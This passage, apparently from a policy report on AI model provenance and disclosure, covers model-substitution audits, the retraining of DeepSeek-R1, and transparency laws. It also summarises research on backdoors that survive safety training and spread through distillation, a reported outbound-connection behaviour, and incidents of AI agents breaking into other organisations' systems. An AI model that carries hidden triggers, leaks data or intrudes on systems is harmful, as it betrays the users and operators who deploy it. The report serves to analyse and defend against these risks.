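Several developers thought Cohere was overstating the problem. The task involved a program for transferring files, so the model may have been trying out a related command, or repeating an address it had seen in training. The file held only a fixed test string. When VentureBeat checked the storage address, it did not exist. Cohere also competes with Alibaba and published no equivalent results for its own models or anyone else's.

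On this evidence, the critics are probably right that nobody designed the model to spy. But an otherwise harmless behavior learned in training could leak data if the model had access to a company's systems. Blocking outgoing connections would stop the leak whatever its cause, and is much easier than running the hundreds of thousands of tests needed to find the behavior.

### Checking which model a service runs

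Test results are useful only if the product keeps using the model the builder tested. A hosting company that rents a model to builders could save money by running a smaller or more heavily quantized one instead. In the summer of 2024, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 services offering Llama models with the weights Meta had released. Eleven gave measurably different answers. Quantization or an added feature could explain the differences without any intent to deceive, but customers would not have known about the change.

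Unofficial resellers are riskier. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini more cheaply, or in countries where the developers don't offer it. Of the 24 models they tested from three popular resellers, 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google but only about 37% through the resellers. The team identified 17 resellers in total and found 187 research papers that had used one of them.

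Asking a model its name is the simplest way to check which model a host is running, but it is nearly useless because the host can tell the model what to answer. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantized version, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Comparing the probabilities that a model gives to each word is more reliable, but some suppliers, including Anthropic, did not provide these when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025. A dishonest host can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

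*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to catch a host that replaces only some of its answers. The auditor sends 200 requests, then uses its own copy of the claimed model to score how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest host's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first corrects for a common shift. It then counts the answers that still score more than three standard deviations above what the model would normally produce. The requests cost less than 16 cents.

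In 13 of 16 set-ups where another model supplied a tenth of the answers, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. It wrongly flagged honest hosts in at most 6.9% of audits. But it detected none of the 10% substitutions when the substitute was the previous Qwen release on its developer's own platform, with ordinary user settings. A customer may care less about a substitution between such closely related models, though the two versions could still differ on safety.

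*AgentProv* (2026) found that a hidden system prompt can change a model's writing enough to make an honest host fail an audit. *AgentProv* therefore compares the model's choice of tools instead of its writing. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that a new system prompt could change those choices as well.

An auditor also needs a trustworthy copy for comparison. Anyone can download Qwen, and a reseller's customer can compare the reseller's Claude with Anthropic's. Anthropic's direct customers can compare the service only with their own saved answers. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware, which can issue a signed statement of which program is running. That could show which model a supplier is serving, but only if the supplier agrees to use the hardware.

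### Retraining DeepSeek-R1

Testing may reveal a fault that a builder can fix. Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, users found that it evaded questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or repeated the Chinese government's position. Two American companies retrained it and published the results.

| | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Company and date | Perplexity, February 2025 | Microsoft, April 2025 |
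| Training data | 40,000 prompts in several languages, drawn from about 300 topics censored in China | About 350,000 examples in several languages on topics where R1 was biased, and 110,000 public safety examples |
| The company's own test | More than 1,000 questions | About 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, and a set of harmful requests |
| Reported result | Answered sensitive questions, with reasoning about as good as R1's | Answered 99.3% of the prompts, similar to R1 1776, with less harmful output than either other model |

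Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, had experts list the censored topics. It then selected questions on those topics from users who had agreed to let it train on their data. Good answers were harder to find than questions, because each answer needed accurate facts and a convincing chain of reasoning.

R1 was also too willing to help with harmful requests. Training a model to stop refusing political questions does not fix that, so Microsoft added examples of requests the model should refuse. A comparison with R1 1776 suggests that this worked, though Microsoft ran the comparison itself. A high response rate also shows only that the model answers, not that its answers are accurate.

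In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on tests by the developer xlr8harder in which Perplexity's R1 1776 still refused many requests written in Chinese. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler et al., 2025) examined a smaller version with 70 billion parameters. Attempts to draw censored answers from it failed, but a quantized copy gave refusals in line with the Chinese government's position. Compressing the model had apparently undone part of the retraining. Builders should therefore test the exact copy they plan to run, in every language their customers use.

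Both projects show that a company can greatly reduce a known fault without training a new model. But the companies could not remove faults they didn't know about. CrowdStrike's findings on R1's insecure code came months after both projects had finished, so neither company had a reason to include examples that would correct that fault.

### Hidden behaviour after further training

Retraining works on the situations its examples cover, so it does little directly to remove a backdoor triggered by a phrase that appears in none of them. Behavioural testing has the same limitation, and experiments since 2024 suggest that the problem is real.

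Chang and colleagues summarise two of the main results, both from 2024. In one study, researchers gave models harmful behaviour that appeared only on a certain cue. The behaviour survived standard safety training, even when the training included attempts to provoke it. The other study found that specially built backdoors can pass from a teacher model to its student through distillation.

Ordinary traits can also spread this way. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model with a preference, such as a liking for owls, write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists picked up the preference. The numbers had no visible connection with owls, so reading the training data would not have revealed it. The effect appeared when both models had started from the same, or nearly the same, base model.

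In these experiments, researchers created the trait and then looked for it, so the results don't show that Kimi, Qwen or any other widely used model contains a backdoor. Many traits also fade with further training. But the experiments weaken the argument that extensive additional training, like Cursor's or NVIDIA's, makes a model independent of the one it was built from. A builder worried about sabotage would do better to restrict what the model can access, for instance by keeping it away from passwords, than to hope that more fine-tuning has removed the problem.

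### Training from scratch

The most thorough way to know a model's ancestry is to train it from random weights. Arcee, a small American company that used to retrain other developers' models for its customers, trained its Trinity family this way. It gave three reasons when it announced the first Trinity models in December 2025. Further training could no longer improve existing models enough for some customers' work. Corporate buyers were asking where a base model came from, what data had gone into it and which licences applied. Arcee also wanted control of the whole process for its future products.

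The second reason is unusually direct evidence that provenance can influence a builder. Arcee had something to sell to those buyers, so it had an incentive to stress their concerns. But it also said the Trinity models cost about $20 million in total, and spending that much with only around 30 employees makes the reason more believable. Still, it was one of three reasons, and Arcee might have gone ahead for performance alone.

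The largest model, the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large, followed in January 2026. Arcee described an early version as roughly level with Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had released nine months before. That is impressive for the money, but a builder who only wanted the strongest open-weight model had better choices. Arcee released the weights under a permissive licence but did not publish all the training data, so its customers have to trust its account of what the model was trained on.

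Olmo and Apertus let customers check for themselves how the models were trained. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its data, code and intermediate checkpoints, along with a tool that finds passages in the training data matching a model's answer. The institute estimated that computing for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model cost about $2.75 million, based on 56 days with 1,024 processors at $2 an hour each. It reported that the model's results were close to those of Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size, though Alibaba has since released Qwen3.8.

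Training the 70-billion-parameter version of the first Apertus, released in September 2025, took about six million processor-hours, which would cost $12 million at the same hypothetical $2 an hour. Its developers used a public supercomputer and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including pages collected before the owners objected. Few companies could justify that expense just to know what data their chatbot was trained on, but they can download Olmo or Apertus for free.

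There is little sign that many companies reject models because their training data is undisclosed. Cursor and Airbnb, for example, chose Chinese models with undisclosed training data for their performance, speed or price. A fully open model may still suit an undemanding task at a public body that has to account for its data.

Even these models are not entirely free of outside influence. More than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens used for Trinity Large were synthetic, meaning that other models had written or reworded them. Olmo 3 learned to reason partly from examples written by QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, and the Allen Institute published those examples. A lineage test on Olmo 3's weights would correctly show no Chinese ancestor, but a company that chose the model to avoid any Chinese influence would not have avoided it.

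## Whether buyers' pressure makes developers disclose

The Allen Institute is a non-profit, so it can publish Olmo's training data without considering whether this will win customers. A company that sells models needs a business reason to do the same. Customers could provide one by assuming the worst about any developer that doesn't disclose. In its simplest form, the economic theory of disclosure predicts that this would lead almost every seller to disclose voluntarily. Foundation model developers disclose far less. The theory can explain much of the gap, because buyers have little reason to pay for protection against harm to other people.

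### From hidden quality to unravelling

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't. Buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that too little and won't sell, so the average car on sale gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners drop out. In the extreme case, only the bad cars, or "lemons", remain on sale.

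An AI developer has already paid to train its model, so unlike the owner of a good used car, it will rarely withdraw a good model just because buyers can't recognise its quality. But it will have less reason to spend money on things buyers can't see in its next model, such as clean data or thorough safety tests.

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separate papers on why sellers might disclose their quality voluntarily. If sellers can prove their quality for free, the best seller will do so, since buyers would otherwise assume its product is average. Buyers then know that the best product isn't among the unproven ones, so they think less of those. This gives the next-best seller a reason to prove its quality too, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling.

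Proof usually costs something, and the cost stops the process early. Let *q* be a model's quality, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and suppose buyers pay exactly the quality they expect. Disclosure costs *c*. If every developer above some threshold *t* discloses, the silent ones lie between 0 and *t*, and buyers pay them the average, *t*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold earns the same either way:

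t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

With *c* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2, and the lowest fifth of developers stay silent. Buyers first pay 0.5 for every model, so developers above 0.6 gain by disclosing. The rest average 0.3, so buyers lower their price to 0.3 for undisclosed models, and developers above 0.4 also gain by disclosing. The threshold then falls to 0.3, then 0.25, and approaches 0.2.

### Harm to people who aren't the buyer

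In this calculation, buyers get the full benefit of quality. Safety is often different. Let *q* now stand for safety, so that a model's expected harm is 1 − *q*, and let *w* be the share of that harm that the buyer bears. Buyers will pay only *w* times as much for any improvement in safety, which changes the threshold:

w·t − c = w·t/2, so t = 2c/w

The table shows the share of developers that stay silent.

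| Cost of disclosure | Buyer bears all the harm (w = 1) | Half (w = 0.5) | A fifth (w = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 40% | All |
| 0.2 | 40% | 80% | All |

When *w* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.1, even a perfectly safe developer could raise its price by only 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1. That just covers the cost of disclosure, so no developer discloses. Buyers would then be right not to treat silence as a sign of poor safety, because the safest developers are silent too.

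These numbers are only illustrations, but cases near both ends of the scale are easy to find. The furniture shop pays for nearly every mistaken refund its assistant promises, but it loses nothing if someone uses the same model to break into a hospital's computers. It would have no commercial reason to pay more for a model that refuses to help with break-ins, or to ask whether the developer had tested for this. An indemnity has a similar but smaller effect, since it lowers *w* for the losses it covers.

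The drawbacks of disclosure also vary, and go well beyond the work of writing a report. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data. Google told Wan's team that figures for training compute, the amount of computing used to make a model, could help rivals work out its methods.

Training compute may be the hardest information for buyers to get from developers. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that developers could publish it immediately because they already know it. She quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as wanting to be "extremely transparent". The figure could help the public follow the pace of AI development, but it would barely help a company choose a customer-support assistant.

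### Truthful claims, attentive buyers and real alternatives

Unravelling also requires that sellers can't get away with false claims. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, count a seller's statement as disclosure only if someone can independently verify it. Much of what AI developers publish can't be verified this way, including the safety figures that Abraham and Bucknall examined. If a careless developer can publish a reassuring report as easily as a careful one can, such reports won't help buyers tell them apart.

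Buyers' pressure also depends on their treating silence as a bad sign. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this with a laboratory game in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the people facing silence weren't suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the players who withheld information had correctly predicted how the others would react, so their silence made sense. VoxEU, an economics site, concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what silence implies.

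The model can show how much this matters. Suppose a share *a* of buyers reason as the theory requires, while the others assume that a silent developer is average, at 0.5. If the price reflects the average of their estimates and buyers bear all the harm, the threshold becomes:

t = (2c + 1 − a) / (2 − a)

If disclosure costs 0.1 and only half the buyers are attentive, about 47% of developers stay silent, compared with 20% when all buyers are attentive. Even if disclosure were free, a third of developers would stay silent when half the buyers are attentive.

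Finally, a buyer who objects to a developer's secrecy needs an alternative supplier that discloses more. A builder who wants information about training data will probably have to accept a weaker, fully open model. By some measures, a builder can leave a closed supplier over price or control without losing much ability. In September 2026 Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a general index of ability, at 60% of the price.

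### Disclosure in other markets

Sellers have sometimes set up disclosure systems without a law requiring them. Dranove and Jin's examples include the Chicago Board of Trade, which began grading wheat in 1848, and a laboratory that American fire insurers founded in 1894 to test electrical devices for a fee. Their review also concludes that unravelling often fails in practice. For example, makers of healthier foods volunteer nutritional information, while makers of less healthy foods often don't, according to research summarised in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026).

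*Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2015) studied eBay UK's "top rated seller" badge, using variation in who held it that resembled an experiment. The badge raised demand most where few other sellers had one, where competition was strong, and for sellers with a short record. By analogy, a little-known developer should gain more from openness than OpenAI, which buyers already know.

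In the theory of unravelling, silence looks worse as more sellers disclose, so the pressure on the remaining ones should grow. But on eBay, the badge was worth less when more sellers had it. The comparison isn't exact, because eBay, not the sellers, decided who got the badge. Still, the finding suggests that disclosure could stall after a few developers have used it to stand out.

Erlei and colleagues studied buyers of AI. Participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and in each of ten rounds they could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". Some participants saw nothing about the systems' quality, while others saw how accurate each one was. Those who saw the accuracy chose better systems, and the improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, but they didn't use AI any more often.

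Another group faced a market with many lemons but could see the quality of each system's data. They avoided the lemons, yet handed over only about 58% of their decisions, even though the good systems were right 90% of the time. Their results were about 20% worse than if they had handed over every decision. So disclosure can direct customers to better products, but a developer can't count on complete openness to increase its sales. The experimenters guaranteed that the information was true and decided who would see it, so the study doesn't show whether real sellers would volunteer it.

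### Three years of transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the best record of what developers choose to publish. It scores developers out of 100, giving one point for each item they disclose. The items cover how the developer built the model ("upstream"), the model itself, and its distribution and use ("downstream"). In the 2025 edition, two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Developers could then object or add information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

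| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of the information | Researchers searched public documents | Developers submitted reports | Seven developers submitted reports, researchers compiled six |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

The average score rose by 21 points and then fell by 17, but neither change reflects openness alone. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) relied on what developers had already published. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers asked developers to write reports, which on average included information they had never made public on 16.6 items.

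For 2025, the researchers kept only nine of the hundred items unchanged. They wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. For example, a developer could no longer earn a point by saying that its language model could do "text generation". They also added four companies that scored between 14 and 32, which lowered the average. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years also got lower scores. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72.

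Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Developers also became less willing to take part. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies Stanford CRFM contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

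If buyers were penalizing developers for not disclosing information, participation should have risen as businesses bought more AI. But the Index counts only public information, and a large customer such as a bank could learn a good deal about a model in confidential negotiations without changing the developer's score. Low scores are therefore stronger evidence that buyers haven't brought about public disclosure than that they have learned nothing. Small builders don't benefit from what developers tell large customers in private.

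### What developers still keep to themselves

| Subject | Average share of items disclosed, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Size and content of training data | 15% |
| Computing used in training | 26% |
| Where the data came from | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Protections built into the model | 37% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Release, versions and terms | 69% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Protections and guidance for later use | 75% |

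Developers mostly publish what customers need to use the product and what helps sell it. Twelve of the thirteen developers released test results on their models' capabilities. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch, and only IBM let outsiders repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results are good advertising, whereas a report on risks could help someone sue.

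Even the capability scores that developers advertise are hard to check, because no developer disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model may score well partly because its training data included the questions, so a buyer comparing two models' scores can't tell how much of the difference comes from ability.

Many developers now openly decline to answer some questions. Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the hundred items. Google declined to answer 30 and sometimes gave a reason, such as the risk that details of its training data could help an attacker poison it. Only IBM disclosed where its licensed data came from.

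Anthropic and OpenAI only partly fit this pattern. Both are among the most successful developers, and each disclosed 60% of the items on risks and 80% of those on built-in protections, but at most three of the 34 upstream items, which cover how a model is made. Their customers may value the safety information, but governments, journalists and the companies' own staff also want it, and the Index scores can't show whose demand led to the disclosures.

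### Developers that sell mainly to businesses

Business customers have more reason than consumers to care where a model came from, because they put their names on products built with it. The scores appear to support this.

| Main customers | Developers and their 2025 scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Amazon 39 | 68 |
| Businesses and consumers | Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, xAI 14 | 30 |
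| Consumers | Meta 31, Midjourney 14 | 22.5 |

The gap is widest for upstream items, where the business sellers earned about five times as many points as the rest. Wan and colleagues suggest that the gap is due to customers, since a company that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and may want assurances about the model's data. IBM appeals to the same concern when it advertises that "Enterprise AI demands enterprise-grade trust".

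This is reasonable evidence that some developers see openness as a selling point, but much weaker evidence that customers forced them to be open. All four business sellers wrote their own reports, and companies that did so averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the rest. Writing their own reports doesn't explain all of the business sellers' lead, because Google, OpenAI and Meta also wrote theirs and averaged only 36. But Amazon scored two points lower than Google, despite its many business customers.

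The classification is also crude. A company counts as selling to both groups if it has a consumer app on Google's Android store and sells access to its model directly. Anthropic therefore shares a category with DeepSeek, even though Anthropic's sales to businesses are very large.

Cohere, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which have many business customers, aren't in the table because they declined to take part in 2025. One company that declined said this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers, which is the opposite of what the pressure theory predicts. If the companies most willing to disclose were also the most willing to be scored, the average of 68 is too high.

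The earlier scores are another reason to doubt that buyers' pressure makes developers disclose. In 2023 AI21 Labs scored 25 and Amazon 12, which put them among the three worst. Demand from business customers may have grown since then, but the researchers also began asking for reports in 2024. AI21's score jumped to 75 that year, with about half its points coming from newly published information. The researchers' request is the more obvious cause, even if AI21 thought a good score would help it find customers.

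IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs may also have risked less by disclosing their methods, because other developers aren't trying to catch up with their models and would learn less from them than from OpenAI's. Like the eBay sellers with short records, Writer and AI21 can use openness to get noticed. Stanford HAI attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. This explanation is hard to reconcile with strong customer pressure, which should have pushed the other companies selling to businesses closer to IBM's level of disclosure.

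### What has led developers to disclose

In a convincing case of customer pressure, customers would ask for particular facts, and the developer would publish them and give the request as its reason. Arcee comes fairly close, since buyers' questions about provenance were one of its reasons for training the Trinity models from scratch. But those buyers got a model with a simpler history, not the full training data. The consultant who told Balayn and colleagues that a white paper had helped win over a customer did not say that the customer's demands had led the supplier to write it.

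Other disclosures have clearer causes that don't involve customers. Cursor named Kimi as the base of Composer 2 after a developer found the name in its network traffic. Airbnb and DoorDash gave details of their Chinese models to congressional investigators. Fourteen developers sent reports to the 2024 Index because researchers asked for them and planned to publish a comparison. In each case, an outsider either found the information or could embarrass the company.

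Customers may also ask for transparency that reveals little about how a developer made its model. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) asks product teams to rank types of information they might want when choosing a model. The options include training data and comparative test reports, but also citations and confidence measures that a team could show its own users. A developer can please customers by adding citations to a chatbot without revealing anything about the model's training data.

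### Customers after safety incidents

Incidents are another test of market pressure, because customers can learn of them even when a developer would prefer to hide them. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counts a record 362 reported AI incidents in 2025. The total doesn't show how customers reacted, and many customers would struggle to connect an incident with the model they use. Dranove and Jin describe the same difficulty with cars and hospitals, where buyers often can't tell whether a defect caused a bad result.

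Some well-known cases from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of how customers react. An agent built with OpenAI's technology broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, yet Hugging Face later joined OpenAI's trusted-access programme. In Ramp's data on American companies' spending that summer, OpenAI gained ground on Anthropic, which doesn't suggest that customers were rushing to leave. But some of that spending may have come before the attack, and companies tied to a contract can't leave immediately.

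The US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline over a gap in its safeguards, and some of Anthropic's customers asked for it back. Their later complaints were about price and data retention.

Bad publicity evidently didn't stop developers from using DeepSeek's models on a large scale either. Eleven months after American government testers reported how easily they could jailbreak its R1 model, a newer DeepSeek model was the second most used on OpenRouter, though the newer model may refuse more often.

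In each case, most customers had suffered no harm themselves, so a low value of *w* would predict a small reaction. Buyers have been much stricter about risks to themselves. Microsoft barred its staff from using DeepSeek's app because of where their data might go, and film studios restrict AI tools that could expose them to copyright disputes.

However, total spending can hide many departures. Some customers may have stayed but given the model less access to their systems, a sensible response that sales figures would miss. A proper test would compare the change in contract renewals after an incident with the change at a rival that had none.

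### The best case for market pressure, and a reply

Business customers are much better placed to press for disclosure than the players in a laboratory game. They buy repeatedly, employ engineers and lawyers, and sometimes spend enough to negotiate. Jin and colleagues found that people who lacked repeated feedback were not suspicious enough, but a company that has used three suppliers in two years has had plenty of feedback. Large buyers can also make information a condition of payment. Many American insurers refuse to pay for treatment at hospitals without recognised credentials, and a few banks and cloud companies could likewise refuse to pay for undocumented models.

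Public bodies could do this too. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for choosing language models in the German public sector, includes a matrix for checking a developer's documentation of its model. It argues that poor documentation shifts the work of judging risks from the developer to the institution adopting the model. If several governments refused to buy models that failed such a check, developers would have a strong reason to improve their documentation, and smaller customers could read what the developers published. Openness might also help a newcomer take business from an established rival. Dranove and Jin mention the common belief that strong reviews in *Consumer Reports* helped Japanese carmakers succeed in America in the 1970s.

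This is a good argument for expecting more disclosure about accuracy, data storage, version changes and copyright, because a large buyer has money at stake in each and the developer knows it. It is much less convincing for disclosure about harm to strangers, because a bigger or cleverer buyer doesn't necessarily bear more of that harm. A buyer with better lawyers may even bear less of it, if they get the developer to promise compensation for the buyer's own losses.

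Fire insurers in 1894 had a direct financial interest in safer wiring because they paid for electrical fires, including fires that spread from one insured building to another. Insurers could play a similar part in AI if they covered harm to third parties and charged less for well-documented models. But many are moving towards excluding AI from ordinary business policies, which removes their reason to find out which models are safer.

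Governments are the most likely exception among buyers, because they have to care about other people. A health ministry that buys a chatbot may also have to deal with the consequences if the same model helps someone attack a hospital. But unlike ordinary customers, governments don't have to work out on their own what to ask. *MÖVE* took the criteria for its documentation check from the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act.

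## What disclosure laws require and what they have changed

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed disclosure law for foundation models, and the code of practice behind *MÖVE*'s checklist sets out how developers can comply with it. The Act requires developers to give different information to the companies that build on their models, to the regulator and to the public. Builders get a lot of information about how to use a model but very little about its dangers.

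### What the AI Act gives each reader

Annex XII of the Act lists what a developer must give to companies that build its model into their products. Most of it is practical information for installing and using the model, such as what the model is for, what inputs it accepts, how much text it can handle at once, and which licence applies. It also covers the types of training data, where the data came from and how the developer cleaned it. Annex XI is a longer list for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and for national authorities, who can ask for the information when they need it. The code's documentation form merges the two lists and marks who receives each item.

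| Information | Builders | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, licence, inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Base model, if there is one | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the training summary |
| Number of parameters | A range | The exact figure | Not required |
| Origin of training data | Broad types of source | Also how the developer obtained and selected it | A summary |
| Checks for biased or unsuitable data | No | Yes | Not required |
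| Computing and energy used in training | No | Yes | Not required |
| Assessment of severe risks, for the most capable models | No | Yes | A summary, where it would help reduce the risk |

A builder can ask a developer that signed the code for any other information it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits, and should normally get an answer within 14 days. The developer can still withhold trade secrets. The furniture shop could ask about the languages the model supports or its known errors. The developer's report on whether the model could help someone attack a hospital goes to the AI Office, and the shop has no right to see it.

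Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from both annexes unless the model is among the most capable. They must still publish a summary of the training data. Someone who builds on a small open-weight model may therefore have the weights to test but no right to the documentation the annexes require.

The public summary follows a six-page template that the AI Office issued in July 2025. Developers name the large public datasets they used and the websites they scraped most heavily, and state whether they used customers' data or text generated by other models. For licensed data, they need only confirm that they have licences and give the type of content. According to the Act's preamble, the summary is meant to help people with "legitimate interests", such as copyright holders, enforce their rights. Builders can read it too, but the Commission didn't design it to help them choose between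 models.

The template also has a field for the base model, which could have mattered to Cursor's customers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that further trains someone else's model counts as a developer itself if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Cursor estimates that it used about three times as much computing on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on Kimi. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model on the European market, Cursor probably had to publish a summary naming Kimi as soon as it launched the model. But it launched in March 2026, before anyone could fine a company for leaving out that information.

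### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the duties began. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, test models, order changes, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

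The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than thirty developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish trade site TIC's en la Web, describes two sets of questions. One covered the safety of the most advanced models. The other covered copyright and transparency, and went mainly to developers that had neither joined earlier voluntary talks nor published a training summary. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the same number of companies and the same subjects.

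The Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. It found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, but the Commission's spokesman told journalists in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still asking questions in late November.

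A customer who finds OpenAI's account of an incident too thin can complain or leave. Through requests like these, the AI Office can demand a better account and fine the company if the reply is misleading. But it first has to know about the incident. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to Yicai.

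Staffing may also limit enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Builders have gained one direct tool, an AI Office channel for complaints that a developer's documentation, copyright policy or security falls short of the Act. Before this, a builder who got poor documentation could do little except argue with the supplier or switch to another.

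An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has meanwhile weakened builders' reasons to ask for information about the models they use. Companies that make high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, will need that information to meet their own duties. The Omnibus postponed those duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It did not postpone the duties of foundation-model developers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the AI Office alone now supervises products that a developer builds on its own model, so the same officials can trace a fault from GPT to ChatGPT.

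### California's and New York's laws

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. Legislators justified the law partly as a way to help buyers. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a state assembly committee argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data a product was trained on. Industry objected that the terms were vague and that the disclosures would expose trade secrets. Before the bill passed, legislators changed "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give the number of data points as a range.

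The second law, SB 53, also took effect in January 2026 and covers only developers of the largest models. They must publish a report with each new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and summarise the results of those assessments. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These incident reports are confidential.

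The legislature acknowledged that the major developers voluntarily publish safety frameworks, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. Its findings are reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers.

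| Law | Main content | Main readers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | Summary of training data | The public, including buyers | $2,500 per violation |
| SB 53 | Safety framework and reports on new models | The public | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 | Serious incidents | State officials | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | The public and state officials | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

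A builder can read anything these laws make public, and might use an SB 53 report to compare two developers' safety tests. The AI Act gives builders a separate right to information, but none of these three laws does. Unlike an ordinary disclosure law, SB 53 also allows a large developer to be fined for breaking its own published framework. The attorney general can enforce the framework even if no customer has read it.

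### When the government is the buyer

The US government also gets documentation by making it a condition of purchase. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies that before buying a language model, they must obtain at least an acceptable-use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, such as how the developer trained the model or the instructions in its system prompt, but should avoid demanding especially sensitive material like the weights.

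This memorandum was written to carry out an executive order against "woke AI", which requires models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The documents therefore have to help an official judge whether a model slants its answers, but they needn't show whether it could help an attacker. An earlier memorandum, from April 2025, bars suppliers from training their commercial models on agencies' private data without consent and tells agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier.

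A government has a large customer's bargaining power, but it uses that power to pursue its priorities at the time. The House committees' proposals on Chinese models would add a model's origin to those priorities. A purchasing rule doesn't by itself make a document public, so other builders may never see what the agencies receive.

### What developers have published

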